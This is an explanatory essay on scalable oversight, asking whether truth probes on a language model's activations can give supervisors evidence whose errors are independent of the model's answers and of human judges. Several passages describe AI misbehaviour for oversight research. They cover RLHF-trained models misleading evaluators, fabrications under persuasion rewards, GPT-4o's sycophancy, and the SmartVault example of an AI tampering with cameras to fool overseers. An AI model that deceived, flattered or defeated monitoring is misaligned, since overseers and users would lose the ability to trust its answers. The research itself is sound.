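# Internal representations as an independent source of truth for supervising superhuman models

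## The problem of supervising a model that knows more than its supervisors

Scalable oversight is the part of AI safety research that studies how to supervise AI models more capable than their supervisors. Developers today supervise a model mostly by having people or other models judge its answers. They use these judgments to train the model and to decide whether to release it. This works as long as the judges can tell right answers from wrong ones. On questions they cannot check, judges rate a wrong answer that looks right as highly as a right one.

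Some researchers therefore want to use the numbers a model computes internally while producing its answer as additional evidence. A model may have worked out the truth and still give a false answer, and the truth might then be recoverable from those numbers. Any method of reading them would also make mistakes, so its value depends partly on whether it makes them on the same questions as the model's answers and the human judges.

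### How developers train a language model

A language model takes in text and outputs a probability for each token (a word or piece of a word) that could come next. In pretraining, the first stage of training, developers run the model over a very large body of text and slightly adjust its internal settings after each prediction to make the actual next token more probable. This makes the model good at predicting text, including text written by people who were mistaken.

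Post-training turns the predictor into something that answers questions and follows instructions. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes the company's procedure. OpenAI first trains the pretrained model on ideal responses, some written by people and some by existing models. It then uses reinforcement learning, in which the model writes responses to a prompt, reward signals rate them, and an update makes the higher-rated kind more likely. The signals cover whether a response is correct, helpful and safe, and whether users like it. When the ratings come from people, the method is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF).

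This second stage has become more important. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), capability improvements since January 2025 have come increasingly from post-training and extra computation at the time of use, and less from making models larger. Flaws in the reward signals therefore matter more.

### Layers, activations and probes

A model turns input text into output probabilities through a stack of layers. Each layer does arithmetic on the results of the layer below and passes new results to the layer above. These results, called activations, are long lists of numbers, with one list for each token at each layer. Training determines what the activations encode, and researchers have to find that out afterwards.

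A probe is a small classifier that does some of this finding out. It takes the activations from one layer and estimates a single property, such as whether the statement the model has just processed is true. Most probes are linear: they multiply each activation by a weight and add up the products. If **h** is the list of activations, **w** the list of weights and *b* a constant, the probe's score is

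*s* = **w** · **h** + *b*.

To build a truth probe, a researcher runs the model on statements known to be true or false, records **h** for each one, and chooses **w** and *b* so that true statements score high and false ones low. This does not change the model.

According to *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* (2026), probing began with Alain and Bengio, who trained linear classifiers on the activations of two image-recognition networks, and Azaria and Mitchell applied it to the truthfulness of statements in 2023. Levinstein and Herrmann then showed that such probes could fail on something as simple as a negated sentence. A probe finds whatever separates the true examples from the false ones in its training set, and that may be a feature that only happens to accompany truth there.

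Researchers usually grade probes by AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which is the chance that the probe scores a randomly chosen true case above a randomly chosen false one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1; a value well below 0.5 means the probe ranks cases backwards. AUROC is convenient because it does not require choosing a threshold above which a score counts as "true". For the same reason, it does not measure how many mistakes the probe will make at the threshold a supervisor eventually chooses.

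### Why answers and judgments go wrong together

A supervisor who wants to know whether a claim is true can look at what the model answers or at what people conclude. Comparing the two would be useful if they were wrong on different questions, but both stages of training tie the model's answers to people's conclusions.

Pretraining can teach a model to give false answers because it trains the model to imitate text. In *TruthfulQA*, Lin, Hilton and Evans (2021) distinguished two reasons a model might output something false. The first is that it has not learned its training text well enough. For example, GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 model, gave 14812 as the product of 1241 and 123, which is about ten times too small. Better learning should fix such errors. The second is that the false answer is a likely continuation of the text. They called these answers imitative falsehoods and expected better learning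 to produce more of them. In their example, the smallest GPT-3 model gave a true but useless answer to a question about smashing a mirror, while the largest predicted seven years of bad luck.

Lin and colleagues' benchmark consists of 817 questions that some people would answer falsely because of a misconception. The best model answered 58% of them truthfully, compared with 94% for a human participant with internet access, and the largest models were generally the least truthful. The 58% is weak evidence about models in general, because those models are long out of date and Lin and colleagues chose more than half the questions by discarding ones that GPT-3 answered correctly. The mechanism matters more here than the score, because an imitative falsehood is by construction something that people believe, and a judge who shares the belief will mark it as correct.

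Post-training could in principle repair this by rewarding true answers over popular ones, but only as far as whoever gives the reward can tell which are true. In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT, which flattered users, validated their doubts and encouraged impulsive decisions. Among other changes, the update had added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The company's early assessment was that the changes together had weakened the signal that kept such behaviour in check, and that user ratings sometimes favour agreeable answers. Before the launch, the model did well on OpenAI's standard tests and the users who tried it liked it, so neither check caught the problem. Some expert testers thought the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI relied on the test results and user feedback and released the update. It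 began withdrawing it three days after the rollout was complete.

People tend to notice flattery eventually. A model that learns errors its judges cannot see is more worrying, but the evidence on this is disputed. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) trained small models to answer questions about long passages and to write programs. The reward for answers came from a reward model, a second network that learns to imitate human ratings because people are too slow to rate everything. The reward for programs came from passing two simple tests, which stood in for the checks their evaluators tended to run. Paid evaluators then had three minutes to check an answer or ten to check a program. Training raised their approval by between 6 and 14 percentage points, while correctness barely changed. In one version of the question task, the share of wrong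 answers that evaluators accepted rose from 41% to 65%.

Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, examined the code and found that the training had cut the passages so short that about 86 to 88% of the questions could not be answered from the remaining text. The reward model received no passage at all. When they fixed these faults in one of the three settings and switched to a newer base model, accuracy rose from 49% to 72% and the model no longer pursued approval its answers didn't merit. They did not repeat the human evaluation or revisit the other two settings.

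The numbers of Wen and colleagues are therefore a poor guide to how often ordinary post-training teaches a model to mislead. They are still informative about what happens when neither the judge nor the model has access to the facts, because training can then improve only the model's persuasiveness. An internal reading could help when the judge lacks the facts but the model has them. A model that never saw the passage has no hidden answer to recover from its activations.

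Chandna and colleagues accept that the underlying incentive is clear in theory and has already appeared in production systems trained on user feedback. A more recent experiment, reported in *Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization* (2026), isolated this incentive by rewarding two small models solely for shifting a listener's opinion. After training, they fabricated more than four times as much per game as before. Persuasion games differ from ordinary ratings of answers, and the paper notes that a fabrication can be an honest confusion on the model's part. Still, the result seems to confirm that rewarding a model for being believed will teach it to make things up unless something counteracts that reward.

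### The guarded diamond

The obvious remedy is to ask the model what it really thinks. *Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, a short statement of the problem by the open-source research group EleutherAI, describes this as reasonable in some contexts but potentially dangerous for models that have learned deceptive behaviour. The standard illustration of what can go wrong comes from the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a non-profit that works on alignment theory. *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) describes an imaginary building, the SmartVault, that contains a diamond. An AI operates the building's many sensors and actuators because the useful sequences of actions are too complicated for people to follow.

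This AI is built around a predictor, which takes the camera footage so far and a candidate sequence of actions, and predicts the video the camera would record if the system carried out those actions. People judge whether predicted videos look good, and a second model learns to imitate their judgments. The system then searches through many action sequences and carries out one whose predicted video the second model classifies as good.

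This procedure checks whether the camera will show a diamond, not whether the diamond is in the room. Some of the action sequences that pass will keep the diamond safe. Others may swap it for a fake or tamper with the camera, and a person watching the footage cannot tell the difference.

The predictor is better placed than its supervisors to know what happened to the diamond. Suppose the diamond is stolen and the doctored camera goes on showing it. A predictor that had followed the theft but missed the tampering would have forecast an empty pedestal. Christiano and colleagues argue that to forecast the video correctly, the predictor must in some sense "know" about the tampering. The theft has affected its computation, even though the video it predicts still shows the diamond.

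Eliciting latent knowledge, or ELK, is the problem of getting a model to reveal what it knows when nobody can trust or check its answers. ARC has no formal definition of "knows" and relies on informal criteria. In the clearest cases, the question concerns something definite in the outside world, some feature of the model's computation reliably tracks that thing, and the tracking helps the model do its own task. The diamond example meets all three criteria. ARC also considers only plain questions with unambiguous answers, leaving aside those that would require explaining new concepts to people. Even so, a model may describe the world in quite different terms from ours, and when ARC announced the report, it identified the core difficulty as learning to map the model's description onto ours.

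Christiano and colleagues think it sensible to have many independent sensors, such as extra cameras, but do not want to rely on them. A sufficiently sophisticated plan might defeat them all, so success would be "at best an empirical contingency". They also dislike the idea of continually adding sensors to protect the diamond from the system that guards it.

"Eliciting Latent Knowledge" starts by attaching a "reporter" to the predictor. The reporter uses the predictor's internal computation to answer questions. People train it on break-ins simple enough for them to be certain what happened, and hope that it will also answer truthfully about complicated ones. But a reporter that works out what a human would conclude from the video fits the training answers as well as one that translates the predictor's internal representation of what happened. The two give different answers only when the human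 is fooled.

### A lower bar

ARC holds proposed solutions to a strict standard. One researcher proposes a training strategy, and another looks for any conceivable way the model might work internally that would make the strategy fail. A single plausible case is enough to reject it. The strategy must also require only a little more computation than training the model without it. ARC is this strict because a method that relies on AI systems being unable to outsmart people could stop working soon after they become able to, with little warning. Christiano put the chance that a solution meeting this standard exists at perhaps 50%.

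Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023), in *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models*, require much less of a method for eliciting latent knowledge (ELK). They experimented on models that they had trained to make systematic errors. In the introduction, they make the decorrelation claim, which is that an ELK method can be useful even if it is no more accurate than the model's outputs or human annotators, as long as its errors are decorrelated from theirs.

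In the SmartVault, for example, suppose a probe on the predictor's activations misclassifies one scene in five. On an ordinary night, it is less accurate than a person looking at the screen. But if its mistakes are spread evenly across all scenes, it still flags four out of five scenes in which someone has tampered with the camera, while the person misses them all. If the probe has instead learned to detect "the video shows a diamond", which coincides with "the diamond is there" in all its training examples, it fails on the same scenes as the person. The probe could have the same overall accuracy in both cases, but it would be useful only in the first.

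Where errors occur therefore matters more than how many there are. Mallen and colleagues set a stricter condition later in the same paper. To be useful for scalable oversight, a method must give reliable answers when neither human experts nor the model's outputs can be trusted. The two statements are consistent if "decorrelated" means that the internal reading stays independent on questions where the other sources are systematically wrong. Independence is worth little on easy questions, where annotators and the model are both usually right.

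Even on that reading, the standard is lower than ARC's. A probe could meet it while failing on many questions, and complete failure on a hypothetical model would not count against using the probe on an actual one. But success then depends on empirical facts about the particular model, which is the kind of dependence ARC wanted to avoid. An internal reading with independent errors amounts to one more sensor, pointed at the model instead of the vault, and success on one model doesn't guarantee success on the next. Measuring whether two sources err together also requires somebody to know the right answers. Mallen and colleagues acknowledge that there is no ground truth to score a method against where human experts struggle, so they train and test on questions with known answers and use the harder ones as a stand-in for questions nobody can check.

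## What a second source adds, and how error correlation limits it

Mallen and colleagues' decorrelation claim applies to any second source of evidence, whether a probe, another model or another human judge. How much the second source helps depends on how often it is wrong, how often it is wrong about the same questions as the supervisor's existing source, and what the supervisor can do when the two disagree.

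### Two sources that answer yes or no

Suppose a model gets a fraction *a* of yes-or-no questions wrong, and a probe on its activations gets a fraction *b* wrong. If their errors were independent, both would be wrong on a fraction *ab* of the questions. The error correlation *r* measures how far they depart from this. To calculate it, a researcher writes down a 1 for each question a source gets wrong and a 0 for each it gets right, and takes the ordinary (Pearson) correlation between the two lists. It follows that

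P(both wrong) = *ab* + *r* · √(*a*(1 − *a*) · *b*(1 − *b*)).

Suppose a model is wrong on 10% of questions and a probe on 20%, so that *a* = 0.10, *b* = 0.20 and the square root is 0.12. If their errors are independent, they are both wrong on the same question 2% of the time. At *r* = 0.5, this rises to 0.02 + 0.5 × 0.12 = 0.08, or 8%.

When two sources are both wrong about a yes-or-no question, they give the same wrong answer, so the supervisor sees them agree. They also agree when both are right, which happens on a fraction 1 − *a* − *b* + P(both wrong) of the questions. If their errors are uncorrelated (*r* = 0), the model and the probe are both right on 72% of questions and agree on 74%, so their shared answer is right about 97% of the time. At *r* = 0.5, they are both right on 78% and agree on 86%, so their shared answer is right about 91% of the time. The model alone is right 90% of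 the time, so agreement from this correlated probe adds only about one percentage point.

| Error correlation *r* | Both wrong | Model and probe disagree | Answer right when they agree | Model's errors revealed by disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2% | 26% | 97% | 8 in 10 |
| 0.25 | 5% | 20% | 94% | 5 in 10 |
| 0.5 | 8% | 14% | 91% | 2 in 10 |
| 0.67 | 10% | 10% | 89% | none |

The bottom row is the highest correlation these error rates allow, because the model and the probe cannot both be wrong more often than the model is. At that correlation, the probe agrees with all of the model's wrong answers but only some of its right ones, so seeing them agree should make the supervisor slightly less confident in the answer. Agreement starts to lower confidence at a correlation of about 0.56.

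So far the supervisor has only been deciding how much to trust an answer. Suppose they must also pick one and cannot investigate. When the model and the probe disagree, the model is right in 18 of every 26 cases at *r* = 0, and in 12 of every 14 at *r* = 0.5. The supervisor should therefore always follow the model at both values of *r*, and accuracy stays at 90%, the same as without the probe.

Making the probe as accurate as the model does not change this. If both have error rate *a* and are both wrong on a fraction *p* of the questions, each is right in half of their disagreements. A supervisor who breaks the tie by tossing a coin is right on a fraction

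(1 − 2*a* + *p*) + ½ · 2(*a* − *p*) = 1 − *a*

of the questions, which is the accuracy of either source alone. The correlation drops out of the formula, so even perfectly independent errors do not help. (This assumes that the supervisor has no other clue, such as knowing that the probe is better on a particular topic or that the model is wrong more often when it answers "yes".)

The second source helps when the supervisor can do something other than pick an answer, such as ask for a review. If every disagreement goes to a reviewer who is always right, the final error rate falls from 10% to 2% at *r* = 0, with 26% of questions reviewed. At *r* = 0.5 it falls only to 8%. There are fewer disagreements to review, but a smaller share of them are model errors. The probe is then hardly better than spot checks, since the 14% of questions on which model and probe disagree contain two of the model's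 ten errors per hundred questions, while a random 14% would contain 1.4.

Engineers have long used pairs of programs in this way. *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) gives two examples. On the Airbus A310, two separately written programs controlled the slats and flaps, and the system disconnected itself if their outputs differed by more than a set amount for too long. Swedish State Railways ran two programs for signalling around Gothenburg and switched the lights to red when the results differed. Neither system needed to determine which program was right, because each had a safe fallback. A supervisor of a superhuman model is in a similar position if they can refuse to carry out a plan or investigate it at length, but in a worse one if they need an answer that nobody can check.

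### Graded scores and third sources

Probes and models can usually give a graded score, not just a yes or no. If one source gives "yes" a probability of 95% and another gives it 30%, a supervisor can give the first more weight because it is further from 50%. The odds multiply if both probabilities are accurate, "yes" and "no" were equally likely to begin with, and the errors are independent given the true answer. Odds of 19 to 1 for "yes" combined with 3 to 7 give about 8 to 1, or 89%. Graded scores can therefore improve a forced choice even when the sources are equally accurate.

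For estimates of a quantity, such as the cost of a plan, the best way to combine two sources has been textbook material for decades. The review *Forecast combinations* (2022) traces it to Bates and Granger, who in 1969 chose the weights that make the variance of the combined error as small as possible. Let σ₁ be the standard deviation of the error of the more precise source, σ₂ that of the noisier one, and *r* the correlation between their errors. If neither is biased, the noisier source should get the weight

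*w*₂ = (σ₁² − *r*σ₁σ₂) / (σ₁² + σ₂² − 2*r*σ₁σ₂)

and the more precise one the remaining 1 − *w*₂. The numerator is positive only if *r* is below σ₁/σ₂, the ratio of the smaller standard deviation to the larger. For a source twice as noisy as the one the supervisor already has, the limit is 0.5. At *r* = 0 such a source gets a weight of 20% and reduces the variance of the error by 20%. At *r* = 0.5 it gets no weight at all.

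A still higher correlation makes the noisy source useful again. At *r* = 0.8 the formula gives it a weight of minus one third, which again reduces the variance by 20%. The noisy source now tends to exaggerate whatever error the two share. If it gives a higher figure than the precise source, both are probably too high, so lowering the precise figure by a third of the gap cancels some of the shared error.

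I would not expect a supervisor to be able to exploit this, and the reason applies to all finely tuned weights.

 

Calculating the weight requires a good estimate of *r*, which has to come from questions with known answers. *Downside-Controlled Online Forecast Combination under Delayed and Revised Outcomes* (2026) shows that uncertainty about the weight increases the combination's error by the variance of the weight multiplied by the variance of the difference between the two forecasts. This is why estimated "optimal" weights so often do worse than a plain average. The usual remedy is to keep the weights between zero and one, which adds a small bias but greatly reduces the variance. A supervisor has even more reason for caution on questions beyond human expertise, where there are no known answers from which to estimate *r*.

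A third source can break ties. Suppose a second probe, also wrong on 20% of questions, is added to the model and the first probe. If all errors are independent, a majority vote is wrong on 7.2% of questions, compared with 10% for the model alone. If each pair has an error correlation of 0.5, the majority is wrong on between 12% and 16%, depending on how often all three are wrong together. The supervisor would then do better to use the model alone, because the two probes outvote it when it is right more often than they correct it when it is wrong.

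Adding more sources of the same kind runs into a floor. The average of *n* equally precise estimates, each pair with error correlation *r*, has an error variance of

σ² · (*r* + (1 − *r*)/*n*).

If *n* estimates each have error variance σ² and every pair of errors has correlation *r*, the variance of their average approaches *r*σ² as *n* grows. At *r* = 0.5, even an unlimited number of estimates can't reduce the variance below that of the average of two independent ones.

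### Why the average correlation misleads

These formulas use a single *r* for all questions, but a supervisor cares about some errors far more than others. Suppose a model answers 10% of questions incorrectly. Half of these errors are ordinary ones, in which the model lacks a fact or makes a reasoning mistake. The other half come from misalignment, in which the model computes the correct answer but gives a different one because training rewarded it for doing so. A probe catches 80% of the ordinary errors but only 10% of those from misalignment. Undetected ordinary errors then affect 1% of all questions and undetected misalignment errors affect 4.5%, for a total of 5.5%. The overall error rate has almost halved, but misalignment now accounts for more than four fifths of the remaining errors.

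The table compares this probe with two others that have different strengths. All three wrongly flag 20% of the model's correct answers.

| Ordinary errors caught | Misalignment errors caught | All errors let through | Misalignment errors let through | Average *r* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 10% | 5.5% | 4.5% | 0.25 |
| 45% | 45% | 5.5% | 2.75% | 0.25 |
| 10% | 80% | 5.5% | 1% | 0.25 |

The three probes have the same accuracy and the same average correlation with the model's answers, but one misses more than four times as many dangerous errors as another.

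A supervisor could also easily overestimate the probe's independence, because people can only mark questions they know the answers to, and a misaligned model may have little reason to answer those falsely. If the model makes only ordinary errors on the test questions, the probe in the top row is wrong on 20% of the questions the model gets right and 20% of those it gets wrong, so its measured error correlation is zero. The probe would pass a test of independence but still miss nine out of ten of the errors it was meant to find.

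In *State-dependent error correlations shape voting thresholds in committees of AI agents*, Li and Hai (2026) modelled committees that approve or reject cases, and allowed the dependence between members' errors to differ between good and bad cases. They fitted the model to 174,384 votes by 28 language models on four yes-or-no benchmarks. Accounting for this dependence, instead of assuming independence, raised the share of variation in the committees' results that was explained (R²) from 0.840 to 0.967. The dependence can also change how many votes a committee should require for approval. A supervisor who combines a probe with a model's answer faces the same choice of threshold, and needs to know how the two err on bad cases in particular.

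### Voters with shared evidence

The idea that several fallible judges can be better than one goes back at least to the Marquis de Condorcet. His 1785 theorem, as described in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021), assumes that each voter is right with the same probability, above one half, and that their votes are right or wrong independently. Under these assumptions, the probability that the majority is right rises with the (odd) number of voters and approaches certainty. Three voters who are each right 80% of the time produce a correct majority about 90% of the time, and eleven do so about 99% of the time.

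Independence here requires much more than voters not talking to each other, because their errors can be correlated anyway. Jurors who vote in secret have still heard the same witnesses, share a language and a way of reasoning, and may have sat in the same hot room. If one juror reaches the wrong verdict, the evidence is more likely to have been misleading, so the others are more likely to be wrong too.

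Holding these common causes fixed restores independence. Given the evidence at a particular trial, learning that one juror is mistaken doesn't change the probability that another is. But the theorem then requires jurors to be right more often than wrong whatever the evidence, and they may not be when a witness lies convincingly. The entry describes a later theorem, by Dietrich and Spiekermann, that requires only a general tendency towards competence. Under this theorem, larger juries are still more accurate, but their accuracy approaches a limit below certainty, equal to the probability that the circumstances favour the truth plus half the probability that they favour neither side. If the evidence is misleading in one trial in ten and favours the truth in the rest, adding jurors can't raise accuracy above 90%.

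Language models and their human judges share much of their evidence, including the text that people write. Another model trained on the same text can be misled by the same evidence. A new source can raise the limit this sets on accuracy only if it depends on something that does not mislead the existing sources. A probe might do this if the model represents the truth internally, but people label the probe's training data, so it can learn their misconceptions.

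### Independently written programs

Knight and Leveson tested whether people who work separately make mistakes independently. Some engineers hoped to make software reliable by having several teams write the same program and using the majority result. They assumed that the versions would fail independently. Some had also proposed testing safety-critical software by running two versions and treating agreement as proof of correctness, but this test cannot reveal an error that both versions share.

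Students at two universities wrote 27 versions of a program that decides from radar data whether to launch an interceptor. The experimenters told them not to discuss the work with each other, and accepted each version only after it passed 200 tests. They then ran every version on a million random inputs and compared the results with those of a program they had already tested heavily.

All 27 programs succeeded on more than 99% of the inputs, and six never failed. But two or more programs failed together on 1,255 inputs, compared with about 126 expected from their individual failure rates if failures were independent. The gap is about 100 standard deviations. On two inputs, eight programs failed at once. Using programs from two universities did not help, since every common fault in the preliminary analysis involved programs from both.

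Two of the explanations they considered are relevant to supervising models. One is that some parts of a problem are harder than others, so different people make mistakes in the same places. For example, more than one programmer checked whether three points lie on a line by testing for an angle of zero, and forgot the case of 180 degrees. The other is that compilers and tests catch unusual mistakes more easily than common ones, so the faults left after testing are more likely to be shared. Post-training may have a similar effect on a model if it removes the errors that human judges notice and leaves those they would make themselves.

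Proponents of the method disputed the experiment, and Knight and Leveson responded in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* that some of the critics' statements about their work were inaccurate. They had concluded that voting between programs may be less reliable than calculations based on independence suggest, not that it is useless, and they warned that their result came from a single application.

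Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026), in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, later gave the same specification to 23 AI models running in five coding systems and asked for programs in three languages. Of 69 attempts, 48 passed the entry tests. On a million inputs, two or more programs failed together 429 times, compared with 115 expected if their failures were independent. Among the 210 pairs of programs that both failed at least once, 121 failed on exactly the same inputs, an error correlation of 1. Many of these pairs came from different companies' systems. The most common mistake was to calculate the circle passing through three points instead of the smallest circle containing them, which is sometimes different.

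Voting still helped, cutting the average number of failures from 387 for a single program to 131 for a majority of three. Much of this gain came from limiting the effect of outliers, since one program's 10,469 failures made up more than half of the single-program total. No group of three failed more than 419 times, but the groups that failed that often did no better than many of their members. Voting seems to have removed the mistakes that only one program made and left the widely shared mistake in place.

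### How far language models err together

Several groups have measured the same thing on ordinary questions. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, were interested in models that supervise other models, and needed a measure of similarity that accuracy alone does not inflate. Two models that are each right 90% of the time must agree on most questions even if their errors are unrelated. They therefore started from an existing measure called error consistency:

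κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement).

Two models agree here when both are right or both are wrong. Chance agreement is how often two models with the same accuracies would agree if their errors were independent. In the earlier example with *r* = 0.5, the model and the probe agree on 86% of questions and would agree on 74% by chance, so κ is 0.12/0.26, or about 0.46.

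Goel and colleagues changed this in two ways for multiple-choice questions. Their measure, Chance Adjusted Probabilistic Agreement (CAPA), counts two different wrong answers as a disagreement, and it uses the probabilities that the models assign to each option. Observed agreement becomes the average over questions of

Σ *p*₁(*o*) · *p*₂(*o*),

where *p*₁(*o*) and *p*₂(*o*) are the two models' probabilities for option *o*. This is the chance that they would pick the same option if each drew its answer at random from its own probabilities. If *q*₁ and *q*₂ are the average probabilities they give to the correct option, and every question has *n* options, chance agreement is

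*q*₁*q*₂ + (1 − *q*₁)(1 − *q*₂)/(*n* − 1).

A CAPA of 0 means that the models agree as often as independent models would, and positive values mean that their mistakes overlap more.

Goel and colleagues applied the measure to 130 models on two sets of difficult multiple-choice questions. They sorted the models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model only with those in its group from other developers. The more accurate the models were, the more their mistakes overlapped. This trend was stronger among models trained to follow instructions. Harder questions showed only slightly more overlap, so difficulty does not seem to explain the trend. Goel and colleagues call their analysis of the causes preliminary. The models they tested are also well behind the current frontier, so it is unclear whether the trend has continued.

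They also found that the overlap distorts supervision. Nine models judged free-text answers from 39 others without seeing the correct answers. All nine gave higher scores to models whose mistakes resembled their own, even after controlling for accuracy. One judge from the Qwen family rated a small Qwen model 71% correct and a larger Llama model 67%, although on the multiple-choice version the Llama model scored 51% and the Qwen model 41%. In a second experiment, strong models trained on weaker models' labels improved more on tasks where the two initially made different mistakes. Both results fit the arithmetic above, but they are correlations. A causal test would require changing a model's errors without also making it worse, and nobody yet knows how to do that.

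*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measured how often two models choose the same wrong answer when both are wrong. The average was 60% across 71 models on Stanford's Helm leaderboard, where picking among the wrong options at random would give 33%. It was 42% across 349 models on a leaderboard run by Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, where random picking would give 13%. These rates differ from *r*, which depends on how often both models are wrong. They determine what share of joint errors would be missed by comparing the models' answers. If two models are both wrong on 8% of questions and choose the same wrong option in 60% of those cases, they falsely agree on 4.8% of questions, and their disagreement still flags an error on another 3.2%.

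A shared origin explains some of the overlap. On the Hugging Face data, with other features held constant, sharing a developer raised agreement on errors by about 7 percentage points, and sharing a basic architecture raised it by about 8. On Helm, a shared developer added only 2 points. Baseline agreement was about 40% on Hugging Face and 60% on Helm, so most of the agreement remains between models from different companies. Here too, more accurate models agreed more on their errors, even with different developers and architectures.

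Kim and colleagues also used models as judges, counting an answer as correct if it matched the judge's own. The judges overrated models less accurate than themselves because they marked shared errors as correct. They underrated more accurate models, because a judge that gets a question wrong marks the right answer as an error. Anyone supervising a more capable model faces this second problem.

In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. At least one model was right on 98.4%, but nobody could have known which one without the answer key. The 98.4% also somewhat overstates what the models knew, because 15 models will cover many of the options by luck.

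For numerical forecasts, *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) found an average error correlation of 0.77 between versions of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions. The correlation was about the same after removing questions whose answers might have leaked into the training data. If the models are equally precise, the three together are worth about 1.2 independent forecasters at that correlation. The paper cites correlations of 0.1 to 0.3 between human forecasters, but these come from earlier research on other questions, so the comparison is rough.

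*Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) reports where such correlations arose among 15 small models answering Fermi problems, which ask for rough estimates of quantities. Individual estimates' deviations from the mean for the same question and run were practically uncorrelated. But the models' average errors on each question had a correlation of 0.83, or about 0.65 by measures less sensitive to extreme quantities. Averaging the estimates therefore reduces the scatter around the shared error but not the shared error itself, as with the jury given misleading evidence.

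Wrong answer keys could produce the same pattern, because models that all answer correctly would be marked wrong together. This is a reasonable worry about every study of this kind, especially about the finding that better models share more errors, because faulty questions make up a larger share of better models' apparent errors. An audit in the Fermi study flagged 5.5% of the questions as possibly mislabelled, and removing them changed the average shared error by only about 5%.

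Using different models helps somewhat. *Smart Alone, Blind Together* (2026) had three copies of the same model interpret a teammate's behaviour. For the Claude models it tested, all three copies were wrong together between 4.7 and 18.6 times as often as they would be if their errors were independent. Most of this excess arose because some teammates were harder to read than others. Mixing different models removed the extra overlap caused by using copies, but not the overlap caused by hard-to-read teammates. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026), which discusses AI models that write and test software, argues that coming from different vendors is weak evidence that models' errors are independent, and that developers should measure the correlation, then repeat the measurement after every update.

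There is less evidence about people judging a model's answers. In 2024, Wen, Zhong and colleagues studied models trained for human approval. In one version of their question task, evaluators caught 59% of wrong answers before the training and 35% afterwards. The model's accuracy barely changed, so the training mainly made its errors harder for the evaluators to see. The size of this shift is unreliable because of the cut-off passages that Chandna and colleagues found. The result still illustrates that the correlation between a model's errors and its evaluators' errors can change during training. The same could happen with a probe if developers reward a model for satisfying it.

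All of these studies compare outputs with other outputs or with human judgments. A probe and the answer it checks have more in common than two separate models do, because both come from the same network, trained on the same text by the same developer. If the model never worked out the truth, a probe on its activations can't find it. The argument for independence therefore depends on errors where the model has worked out the truth but outputs something else.

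## Why activations could hold the truth when the answer is false

A model can work out the truth and still give a false answer only if working out the truth and giving an answer are steps that can fail separately. Researchers who hope to read the truth from activations expect these steps to happen in different layers.

### From the question to the answer

Suppose a prompt lists several quiz questions, each followed by a plausible wrong answer, and ends by asking for the capital of Australia. A good text predictor should continue with another wrong answer, perhaps "Sydney". On the proposed account, the early layers process the words of the question. The middle layers compute facts that help predict the text, such as that the capital is Canberra. The later layers use these facts to produce the answer that fits the context. An error in this last step would make the answer wrong without changing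 the facts computed in the middle layers.

In transformers, the networks behind current language models, each layer adds its results to a running total called the residual stream. A fact from a middle layer can therefore still be there after later layers have produced a different answer.

Some evidence fits this account. *On the Persistent Effects of Lexicality in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that linear probes identified the current token best in the earliest layers and worst around the middle half of the network. The middle layers therefore seem to move away from the exact wording, though this does not establish that they move towards facts. Truth probes provide more direct evidence. Mallen and colleagues found these probes most dependable in the middle layers. Probes on early layers found little signal of any kind, and probes on later layers often followed the model's output instead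 of the truth.

How well a probe detects errors also depends on which token it reads. Orgad, Toker and colleagues (2024), in *LLMs Know More Than They Show*, trained probes to detect errors in the answers of four small models. In a sentence such as "The capital of Connecticut is Hartford, an iconic city", errors were easiest to detect at "Hartford". On trivia questions, a probe on one Mistral model had an AUROC of 0.85 at the answer but only 0.71 at the last token of the response. Probes worked best on the middle layers or somewhat later ones.

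### Burns's argument for a truth representation

Collin Burns, who helped develop an early method for finding truth in activations without labelled examples, gave three reasons in 2022 why a model trained to predict text would represent truth.

1. Truth helps to predict text. If a passage has been accurate so far, its next sentence will probably be accurate as well, so a model gains by keeping track of accuracy, much as it gains by keeping track of whether a film review is favourable.
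2. Networks often store useful features as directions. A direction is a list of weights like the one in a linear probe, and an activation's score along it indicates how strongly the feature is present. If truth works this way, a very simple probe can read it.
3. Truth has a logical structure that few other features share. If a statement is true, its negation is false. A researcher can look for a direction with this property without knowing which statements are true.

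Burns expected this to hold even for questions that no human can answer. He imagined a model so good at predicting news articles from their publication dates that it could predict future ones. Suppose this model reads several very hard questions with their correct answers, followed by another hard question. If it can work out the answer, it should predict that the correct answer comes next. To do so, it has to detect that the earlier answers were correct, which no human could have verified for it. Burns concluded that the model would represent internally whether those answers were true, or that developers could get it to do so with suitable prompts or small changes to training. He assumed that the model would not deliberately obscure its activations, and acknowledged that his experiments on existing models did not test the prediction.

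He also worried that a model's knowledge might not be connected to sentences. MuZero, DeepMind's game-playing program, evaluates positions better than people do, but nothing in its training ties those evaluations to statements in English. A language model might similarly use a superhuman understanding of chemistry to predict experimental results without computing whether a sentence about chemistry is true. A truth probe would then have no representation of the sentence's truth to detect, even though the model had the relevant knowledge.

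The second reason is also weaker for such questions. A model may need to compute whether a hard claim is true, but it might not represent the result along a single direction, or along the same direction it uses for easy claims.

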